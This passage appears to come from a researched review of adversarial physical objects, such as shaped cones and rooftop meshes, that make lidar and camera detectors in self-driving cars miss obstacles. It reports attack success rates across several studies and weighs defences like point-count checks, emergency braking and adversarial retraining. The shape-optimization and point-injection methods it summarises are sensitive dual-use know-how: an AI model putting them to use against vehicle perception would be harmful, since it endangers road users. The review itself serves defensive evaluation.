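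Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested a rule-based system in motion. They coloured one of their flat-faced ornaments to fool SMOKE, the default camera network in Apollo 7.0, and relied on its shape to fool the lidar network, PointPillars. On a simulated drive from 20 m, Apollo's combined perception missed the car in 75.6% of frames. On the same drive, the lidar network alone missed it in an average of 86% of frames with their five uncoloured shapes. Adding the camera may therefore have helped a little, but the paper gives no combined result for an uncoloured ornament, which would show how much the colour contributed. Both road trials used lidar alone.

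Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* that a fusion network can fail even when the image is unchanged. They attacked MVX-Net, which attaches image features to each lidar point, by adding points above cars in KITTI scans. Adding 20 points hid 39 of 100 cars, and adding 200 hid 99.

The added points simulate false returns injected by a laser, and a solid object could not easily reproduce them. The optimizer could place them anywhere in a space 3.6 m square and 1 m high above the car, within the limits of the sensor's fixed beams and a narrow horizontal angle. It also fitted them to each car separately, whereas Abdelfattah and colleagues used the same object for every car. This freedom probably explains much of the gap between 99% and EPNet's 5.9%, although the networks differ too. The paper compares the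 attack with the untouched scan, not with randomly placed points. As with PointRCNN, distant cars were easier to hide than near ones, and missing a distant car leaves more time to recover.

### A simple check for something solid

When an adversarial shape causes a missed detection, the lidar scan still contains points from the cone, or from the car under a rooftop shape. A program without a neural network could count the points above the road in the self-driving car's path and brake if there are enough of them.

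The simulated Apollo either had no such check or had one that failed to stop the car. This fits the design of version 2.0, whose clustering code works only on cells that the network has already marked as obstacles. The defences that Cao, Wang and colleagues tried, such as smoothing the input or retraining the camera network, also left detection to the networks.

How much a separate check would help depends on speed. The cone produces roughly 200 lidar points at 7 m and about 40 at 15 m, the braking distance for 50 km/h. It produces only about eight at 35 m, which Cao, Wang and colleagues give as the braking distance at about 55 mph. Eight points could also come from a plastic bag, water spray, a low branch or an uphill stretch of road. A check sensitive enough to catch the cone at that distance might therefore make the car brake for many harmless things.

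The check should work better for a rooftop shape because the car underneath is much larger. Even at 50 m, the back of the car returns about 40 points. A shape that hides a car from the network may therefore fail to hide it from the self-driving vehicle's full system, and the studies above measure only whether the network misses the car.

### Emergency braking

Some cars have an automatic emergency brake that works separately from the main perception software, often with radar or ultrasonic sensors. Cao, Wang and colleagues say a crash could still happen. They cite a 2019 news article on tests in which these brakes failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time in popular cars, and they point out that a car behind might not stop in time if the car in front brakes hard.

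The 60% figure comes from tests with pedestrians in ordinary consumer cars. It is weak evidence about a stationary cone, and weaker still about the back of another car, since carmakers first built these systems to prevent rear-end collisions. A metal car body also reflects radar strongly even with an object on its roof, unlike a small plastic object on the road. Emergency braking is therefore a better safeguard against hitting a vehicle the detector misses than against hitting a 3D-printed object. Even if the 60% figure did apply, emergency braking would still prevent 40% of the crashes.

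Counting collisions also ignores their severity. A car travelling at 30 km/h whose emergency brakes take effect 2 m before the object still hits it, but at about 21 km/h and with half the energy. The harm also depends on the object. Hitting a hollow plastic cone would do little damage, but Cao, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has made the cone heavy.

They also consider adding radar to the main perception system. They expect this to make an attack harder but argue that it can't rule one out, because an object's shape also affects radar returns and the best radar detectors are also neural networks. They didn't test such an attack, which would require a shape that fools three kinds of sensor at once.

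### Retraining with rooftop meshes

The last premise is that deployed software resembles the software researchers attacked. A company could make its detector differ just by training it on cars carrying unusual cargo, which the KITTI dataset almost entirely lacks.

Tu and colleagues trained PIXOR with one random mesh on the roof of one car in each scan. They made each mesh by scattering 50 to 200 points, joining them into a solid block and removing random pieces from the outside. In a second version, called adversarial training, they alternated between adjusting the mesh to fool PIXOR and adjusting PIXOR to resist the mesh. They started from a new random mesh every 30 steps.

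They then optimized a new shape against each retrained network, which matters because a network could learn to resist old shapes and still fail on new ones. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4% after training with random meshes, and to 10.8% after adversarial training. Average precision on ordinary KITTI scans was 74.37 before retraining, 74.92 with random meshes and 73.97 with adversarial training. Differences that small could be due to chance in training, so the protection reduced benchmark accuracy little or not at all.

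The improvement extended to the altered everyday objects, which neither kind of training had included. The couch's success rate was 12.4% after training with random meshes and 5.6% after adversarial training. The canoe's rate fell less, from 19.6% to 18.7%. The canoe is 3.5 m long, and the random meshes were probably shorter, so the network may have trained on few objects that size.

The remaining 14.4% is hard to interpret. An ordinary chair hid 14.1% of cars from the original PIXOR, so some of these misses may be cars that any cargo would hide. But a stronger attacker might exceed 14.4%. Tu and colleagues searched for the new shape with the same genetic algorithm as before, and Cheng and colleagues later doubled the effect of the original rooftop attack on PointPillars by changing how the optimizer updates the shape.

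The test also covers only one detector and one place on the car. It doesn't show whether training on rooftop cargo would help a detector detect a car with a shape on its boot lid, a cone in the lane or a person behind a large box.

Retraining achieved much less in the MSF-ADV study. Cao, Wang and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data of YOLO v3, their second camera network, but it still missed the optimized bench in 69% of scenes. A brief form of adversarial training lowered the miss rate only to 95%. These figures cover only the camera side, because Baidu doesn't publish the training data needed to retrain Apollo's lidar network. The best of their other defences, median smoothing of the input, reduced the attack's success rate with the cone to 66% without affecting detection of the plain cone. They warn that an attacker who knows about such a defence can usually get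 around it.

### Tested systems and deployed ones

In 2026, Chandorkar et al. found recent lidar detectors just as vulnerable to attack as older ones. Their attacks change the points of a scan directly, so the result concerns the networks' general weakness, not rooftop or roadside shapes. Still, it suggests that a company can't assume a newer detector is robust if nobody trained or tested it for robustness.

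Commercial systems differ from the attacked ones in ways that should matter. Waymo's STELLAR, for example, combines several frames and sensors and was trained on far more driving data than KITTI contains. Of the systems in these studies, Apollo is the closest to a commercial one, but the version that crashed in simulation was current around 2020.

Trials with physical objects haven't shown whether a missed detection leads to a collision. Researchers drove or parked a car and ran a detector on its scans, but the detector's output never controlled a moving car. Cao, Wang and colleagues say that cost and safety kept them from running the whole attack on a real self-driving car. They add that companies such as Waymo also rely heavily on simulation to test their software.

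None of these studies examines crash records or a company's internal tests, so they do not show whether a shaped object has ever contributed to a crash on a public road or how a commercial car would respond to such an object. To identify such a crash, investigators would need the car's recorded scans to show that the lidar hit the object and the detector reported nothing. They would then have to replay the approach with a plain object of the same size to see whether the shape made the difference.
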